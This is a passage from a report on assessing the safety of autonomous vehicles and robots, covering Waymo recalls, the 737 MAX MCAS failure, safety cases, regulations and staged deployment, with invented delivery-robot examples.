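Police blamed the halt on a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. No change in the weather or the streets explains it. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, attributes the halt to the fleet's cloud computing system and reports that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars on 29 April. A shared computer system is a plausible cause when so many cars stop together, but the police did not identify one. Without a confirmed cause, outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu had foreseen the failure or whether any repair has worked.

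The emergency buttons matter whatever caused the failure. If they relied on the same system as the cars, a single fault disabled both the cars and the means of reporting the failure. If they worked but nobody could answer so many calls, the makers had provided enough help for one stopped car but not for a hundred.

### Closed freeway lanes

In San Francisco and Wuhan, the cars stopped where they should have kept moving. On freeways, by contrast, Waymo's cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed. The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator. The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

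| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 (Phoenix) | Review by Waymo's safety committee |
| 19 April | 5 (Phoenix) | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its tracking of closures |
| 18 May | 7 (San Francisco Bay Area) | New limits from 19 May, then a recall of 3,871 cars and new software |
| 1 October – 6 November | 8 | A software update on 6 November |
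| 9 November | 3 | A ban in California, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 cars |

The cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and between the cones in the Bay Area. The notice gives two possible reasons: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car could have driven towards a road crew even if every part worked, because the software ranked the other hazard higher. STPA is meant to find conflicts like this, but the notice does not show whether Waymo had looked for them.

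The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo started returning to freeways on 25 June, after 37 days away, but did not start restoring passengers' freeway rides in California until late July. By October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

The update of 6 November may not have worked either. According to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. But Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars did so on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars and the earlier date is right, the incident happened before the update and is not evidence that it failed.

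California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing, among other reasons, a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its American markets but continued to serve city streets. At the end of November, Waymo still had no other remedy.

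It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. The cars made 13 known entries in spring and 11 in autumn, but Waymo had expanded its service area in California in August. The cars may have passed many more closures in autumn, in which case the failure rate per closure fell. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 on three days. If a particular arrangement of cones misleads one car, it is likely to mislead the next car running the same software. Treating the seven entries on 18 May as seven independent failures would therefore overstate how much evidence they provide. As a simple precaution, the operator can send the other cars another way once one has entered a closed lane.

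Waymo's other recalls concern cars that began to respond correctly but did not complete the response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but might not stop. In the other November recall, a car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, then drove on and crashed after something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates that crash to 8 May.

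An STPA team would have a row for each of these, because STPA involves checking what happens if a system ends a command too soon. The team would still have to think of a lorry passing in front of the officer.

Waymo finished installing the hand-signal fix on 6 November, about six months after the crash. The cars stayed in service throughout, so an availability figure would show no downtime from the fault. Installing an update also doesn't prove that the fault is gone. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the federal regulator is now investigating whether the school-bus update failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

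### A failure that was on the list

Recall notices describe what went wrong but usually omit the assumptions in the maker's hazard analysis. Investigators examined Boeing's assumptions after two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. MCAS acted without the pilots' command, although the plane was not an autonomous system. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The first crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

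Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and classed its effect in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that expectation in a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one problem to deal with. A faulty sensor also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews faced several problems at once with no obvious common cause.

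Boeing had listed the failure but scored it too low. Its test reproduced the effect without the fault that would cause it in real life. The delivery robot's makers would make the same mistake if they tested their remote operators with one robot stuck at an unlit traffic signal. A real power cut would strand many robots and might also shut off the operators' screens.

US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too far.

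### One car and a whole fleet

A car that waits three minutes at a dark junction as a precaution delays a few people, but hundreds of cars doing this on the same evening can block a city's buses and ambulances. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so people might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote workers who answer one car at a time would have trouble working out that order.

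For this reason, an analysis of one vehicle can give the wrong severity score. The delivery robot's makers might score the failure "robot waits for a remote answer" at 2 out of 10, which would be right for one robot. The score should be much higher if the most likely cause is a power cut that makes every robot wait. The makers could add a column to the FMEA for the effect of the whole fleet failing in the same way at the same time.

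The makers of driverless cars have to choose the fallback for each kind of place, and they need a way to move a car if the choice turns out badly. A general rule to keep going when in doubt would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but it would also have sent more cars towards road crews. The cars on the freeways and the flooded roads needed to stop sooner or not enter at all.

Remote workers cannot move a robotaxi that has lost power, and a traffic jam can drain many cars' batteries at once. In July 2026, Waymo's cars disrupted traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, one of the incidents listed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Cars with drained batteries added to the trouble that month.

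Safeguards can also fail because the fleet has outgrown them. Waymo's confirmation checks and its hotline both suited a smaller fleet, and they became inadequate without any change to the software. A company that repeats its safety analysis only after software updates would miss this. It should also repeat the analysis as the fleet grows, for example each time the fleet doubles, and recalculate the queue for remote help under the worst single event it can think of that would leave many vehicles needing help at once.

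San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules, because it had already made improvements. The city has the stronger case, because Waymo's new alert and blackout setting deal with dark signals, but an earthquake could produce many requests at once about blocked streets or lost connections. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not give the supervisors a staffing figure.

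### Missing counts

Like the collections of agent incidents, these investigations do not show how common such failures are. Even if the record is complete, a rate estimated from a single event is very rough. For example, if a fleet has had one citywide outage in five years, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one every 200 years to slightly more than one a year.

Investigations of single failures and outages do not show how many failures a safeguard prevented. Suppose that during a blackout delivery robots ask for confirmation 3,000 times, and three times the operator stops one from rolling out in front of a van (invented figures). The city's logs would contain hundreds of complaints about waiting robots and nothing about the three vans. If the makers then removed the confirmation checks, the robots would wait less, but the change might cause the collisions that the checks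 had prevented.

The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's fix. With it, the cars send fewer requests to staff at dark signals, which is an improvement if most of the requests were unnecessary. Waymo could check this by counting how often staff answered that evening's requests by telling a car not to go.

### Hindsight

Once people know how an event ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects judgements of blame. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people the same evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged the precaution beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

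Doctors show a related bias. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney had anaesthetists review cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

It is easy to make the same error about the blackout, because it now seems obvious that hundreds of cars would ask for help at once. Before December 2025, Waymo had seen its confirmation checks work in smaller outages and had just passed an outside audit, and a reasonable engineer might have found both reassuring. The unanswered hotline calls are better grounds for criticism, because they happened six months earlier and the mayor's office had to step in. The seven cars that entered closed lanes in May are also better grounds, because Waymo's own notice shows that it had taken steps against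 the same problem in April.

Even a warning written before a failure can look clearer afterward than it did at the time. Suppose the delivery robot's makers had listed 150 possible failures, and a power cut then stranded the fleet. An investigator would find "many robots need help at once" on the list and ask why nobody had acted on it, though some of the other 149 entries may have looked just as urgent. A fairer test is to give the list to engineers who have not heard about the outage, with only the documents that existed before it, and ask which ten failures they would deal with first.

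## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

People must decide whether to release an autonomous system before they can see how it performs in use. They have trial results, lists of possible failures, fault trees and simulations, each used to answer a different question. Engineers usually combine these in a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

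A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this robot is safe enough to cross these streets in dry daylight". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Many writers draw this as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. Farrell and colleagues describe its use for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes. They also describe a safety project for drones in mines, which centred on a drone's ability to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal.

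HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes separate cases from the manufacturer and the operator. For the delivery robot, the manufacturer's case would cover the brakes and software, and the operator's would cover the recovery vans and remote staff. A case about the robot alone could be sound and still omit the queue for help during a power cut.

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the case if it proved true. It can concern the claim itself, as when someone has seen the robot roll out in front of a van. It can concern the evidence, if the trial log missed some failures. It can also concern the step from the evidence to the claim, because a faultless trial in June may be weak evidence of how the robot will perform in October. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for catching space debris, in which requirements that looked satisfactory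 in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

### A case for dry daylight

The robot's makers could begin with a narrow claim that covers only mapped crossings in one town, in daylight and dry weather. The table outlines four parts of the case, using invented evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 crossings | 30,000 attended crossings without one | Many were in rain or on wet nights | More crossings in dry daylight |
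| It stops safely if its camera fails | 300 injected failures, all with a safe stop | Water could disable the radar too | Soak the casing until both fail |
| It gets stuck on a crossing on about 1 mission in 2,000 | The fault tree | A power cut could make every robot ask for help | Check the queue before leaving the kerb |
| It stops work before rain or dusk | Tests of its rain sensor and clock | A shower could start far from the depot | Test the journey home in rain |

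The doubt in the first row is serious. If the 30,000 crossings followed the yearly mix of weather, only 21,000 were on dry days. By the 3/n rule, those 21,000 support a limit of one dangerous mistake in 7,000 crossings, which misses the target. The makers need another 9,000 dry-day crossings, which twenty robots could make in about two weeks of dry weather.

The last row shows that a limit on use is also a claim that needs evidence. When a shower starts, the robot can either wait at the kerb, which adds downtime, or drive home in conditions the case does not cover.

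The makers could add rain by day and then wet nights, each after 30,000 attended crossings in those conditions without a dangerous mistake. Twenty robots make 640 crossings a day, and a fifth of the year's crossings are in rain, so the rain stage would take about eight months. The wet-night stage would take about fifteen. A strong prior of 90% confidence could reduce the number of crossings needed to 8,300, but it would be hard to justify for software that misjudges one wet-night crossing in five.

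### How well safety cases work

There is little direct evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but such disasters were already rare and other safety rules changed too, so it is unclear how much the safety cases contributed.

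The best-known failure involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the chance to find the design flaws behind the fire.

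In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a robot is safe will look for successful trials. Leveson recommended that engineers try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Listing defeaters partly addresses this bias, but only if someone has the time and independence to pursue them. The makers could give that job to engineers who gain nothing from an early release, and publish which defeaters led to design changes.

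Calculating a single figure for confidence in the argument does not solve the problem. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods in 2017 and showed that the methods could give implausible results. The methods' supporters had usually offered a worked example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

### What the rules require

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways lawmakers can make "safe enough" more concrete. They can give makers metrics and checklists, or they can define "safety" and "risk" precisely. Most of the main rules set few numbers and leave makers to justify their own.

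| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Numbers for safety or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition (2023) | None overall; the maker justifies its own |
| ISO 26262 | Vehicle standard, second edition (2018) | Targets for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle standard (2022) | None; the maker sets and justifies a target |
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | An indicative death rate in the 2022 text |
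| UN rules on automated driving | Approved in June 2026; the regulation is due to take effect in January 2027 | None overall; some for manoeuvres |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety principles in draft in June 2026 | None in the draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; the maker declares the accuracy |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance (2023) | None; each organisation sets its own limits |

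UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concentrates on the quality of the safety argument and is not a test. A maker can therefore follow it without reaching a fixed level of accuracy. UL Standards & Engagement reports that the third edition added requirements for the safety case after an incident.

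ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics. It requires more rigorous development where the risk is higher, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. At the strictest level, its usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. That target does not cover software errors or a working camera blinded by glare. ISO 21448 covers the camera, but the manufacturer chooses the acceptable risk and the amount of testing.

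The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the most specific requirements. As first adopted, it suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a criterion for releasing driverless vehicles, though a maker can justify another measure. By the 3/p rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. Makers therefore have to rely on other evidence to argue that their vehicles meet the criterion.

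The regulation also requires a vehicle to diagnose its own faults, recognise limits such as rain, fog and darkness, and stop as safely as possible when it reaches them. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum availability, but the European vehicles must record, to within a second, when they ask a remote operator for help and when the operator responds. An authority with access to those records could calculate how long vehicles wait for a response.

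The UN rules consist of two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports their adoption on 24 June. One of them, Regulation No. 185, must still pass a waiting period and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the other text, a global technical regulation, would not automatically change American law.

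Such rules contain both specific and general requirements. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) suggests a full table of test results for a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance. For a general requirement, the maker needs an argument supported by measurements.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions, and they can use backup or fail-safe plans to provide robustness. The article does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for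 AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to make sure companies had the necessary technical standards first.

Organisations that follow the framework from NIST, the American standards institute, check that a system can fail safely, and they measure its reliability, its robustness and how quickly they respond to failures. They decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

### One score or a minimum for each quality

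Even when a maker has measured everything, the results may conflict. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) explains how the French research programme Confiance.ai proposes to combine them. Assessors arrange the relevant qualities in a tree, choose a measure for each, convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the results. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight reflecting its importance and adds the products.

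Suppose a town is choosing between two delivery robots. It gives accuracy half the weight, robustness and availability a fifth each, and safe stops a tenth. "Safe stops" is the share of injected faults after which the robot reached a safe place. (All figures are invented.)

| Quality | Weight | Robot A | Robot B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
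| Availability | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Safe stops | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Weighted score | | 0.937 | 0.925 | |

Robot A has the higher weighted score, although it ends up somewhere unsafe after four in ten faults. With these weights, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets a five-point drop in the rate of safe stops. If each quality had to reach at least 0.90, robot A would fail and robot B would pass.

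The town could raise the weight on safe stops to 0.15 and reduce the others in proportion, and robot B would then win. But this shows how much the result depends on the weights, which nobody can measure. A seller who knew the scores could propose weights that favoured its own robot.

Mattioli and colleagues point out that a weighted sum treats the qualities as independent, and suggest the Choquet integral as an alternative. With two qualities, it takes the lower score and adds a fraction of the difference between the two. If that fraction is 0.1 when accuracy is the higher score, robot A scores 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.60), or about 0.64, and its accuracy no longer hides its low score for safe stops. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and Confiance.ai's work on combining scores was unfinished in 2023.

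Minimums have drawbacks too. A robot that scores 0.899 fails and one that scores 0.90 passes, although the difference may be chance. If a good robot has a 5% chance of narrowly failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A weighted score helps a buyer choose among robots that pass every minimum, but the minimums themselves do not. The town could use minimums to exclude robots with an unacceptable weakness and a score to rank the rest, provided it set both before seeing the results.

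### How safe is safe enough

People disagree about where to set a minimum level of safety. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. The UK Department for Transport's 2026 consultation on safety principles reports that respondents to the commissions agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. When the government later proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

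The case for a standard near the average human driver is that people also die while deployment is delayed. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled releasing driverless cars when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than human drivers. In most of their scenarios, releasing them at 10% saved more lives over the following decades than waiting, because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and kept improving. That result would not hold if the cars stopped improving or early deaths turned the public against them.

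The Department for Transport proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" driver rather than an average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is also the general standard in the UN rules. Some respondents found it unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

The proposed standard is also hard to measure. The draft says that comparisons with people should represent drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but nobody records such drivers' mileage. The department rejects a numerical target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to test one and partly because crash figures arrive only after release. It would instead assess behaviour, such as noticing hazards and adapting to the weather, and officials have adapted the framework that driving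 examiners use. This is practical but weakens the comparison with human drivers. A short driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume that someone who recognises a cyclist at noon will also recognise one at dusk, which they cannot assume of learned software.

British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a delivery robot makes one dangerous mistake a year, one in a hundred such mistakes injures somebody, and an extra brake costing £200 a year would halve the number of mistakes. The brake would cost £40,000 per injury prevented, and the maker would probably have to fit it even if the robot was already safer than a careful driver. But outsiders would have to trust or check the maker's estimates of cost and benefit.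 Also, without an upper limit on risk, a dangerous robot could pass because every improvement was too expensive.

A comparison with people also depends on which people the machine replaces. The delivery robot might look safe compared with a van but dangerous compared with a courier on foot. The British draft says that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, such as cyclists. This works like a separate minimum within the overall standard.

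### Releasing in stages

Developers cannot directly prove before release that very rare failures are rare enough, so most regulators accept a safety argument beforehand and monitoring afterwards. The UN rules require makers to keep monitoring their vehicles and report safety problems, and the British government must publish a yearly assessment of the whole fleet. The EU has also limited the number of driverless vehicles it approves. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the EU removed this limit for automated valet parking in March 2026.

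A small first stage limits the harm if the safety case is badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 crossings, ten times the target rate. Twenty robots would make about four such mistakes in a week, and 2,000 robots about 450. The makers should notice this within a week or two in either case, so the smaller fleet would do far less damage before they stopped it. If the true rate were only twice the target, twenty robots would make one dangerous mistake every eight days instead of every sixteen, and it could take months to distinguish that rate from the target.

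Critics object that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Attendants, low speeds and public reports reduce this problem but do not remove it. A small fleet also cannot reveal failures that appear only in a large one, such as the backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

### What should reopen an approval

An approval covers the system, place and conditions described in its safety case. When one of these changes, the maker should check which claims in the case depended on it.

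| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the makers should do |
|---|---|---|
| New vision software | Results from trials of the old version | Compare both versions on the same cases, then run attended crossings |
| A new city | Claims about streets, signals and network coverage | Repeat the local tests and attended trials |
| Winter | Claims based on a yearly average | Recalculate with the winter mix, and test ice and low sun |
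| A much larger fleet | The staffing of remote help | Recalculate the queue for the worst shared event |
| An incident nobody had listed | The completeness of the hazard analysis | Look for related omissions as well as the cause |

How many new trials an update needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the update made nothing worse. A maker that had to repeat every trial after a small change to a map might postpone useful repairs. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it exempts changes to a learning system if the maker planned and documented them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The European vehicle rules require every recorded event to include the software version, so an investigator can see whether failures began with an update.

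A new season is easier to overlook because nobody has changed anything. An approval based on the robot's yearly accuracy of 96.3% does not remain valid in winter, when its accuracy is 92.1%. An approval that sets a minimum accuracy for each kind of weather remains valid when wet nights become more common, but it covers only the conditions in the trial. For example, a robot that passed its rain tests in May has not been tested on wet leaves.

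Urgent repairs are the hardest case. If the makers find a fault that could send robots into traffic, waiting weeks for approval means either running robots with a known fault or taking the fleet out of service. Sending the repair to every robot at once risks giving them all a new fault. The makers could withdraw the robots from the affected crossings and install the repair on one robot in twenty, each accompanied by an attendant. They should keep the old version ready to restore, and agree on this procedure with the regulator before they need it.
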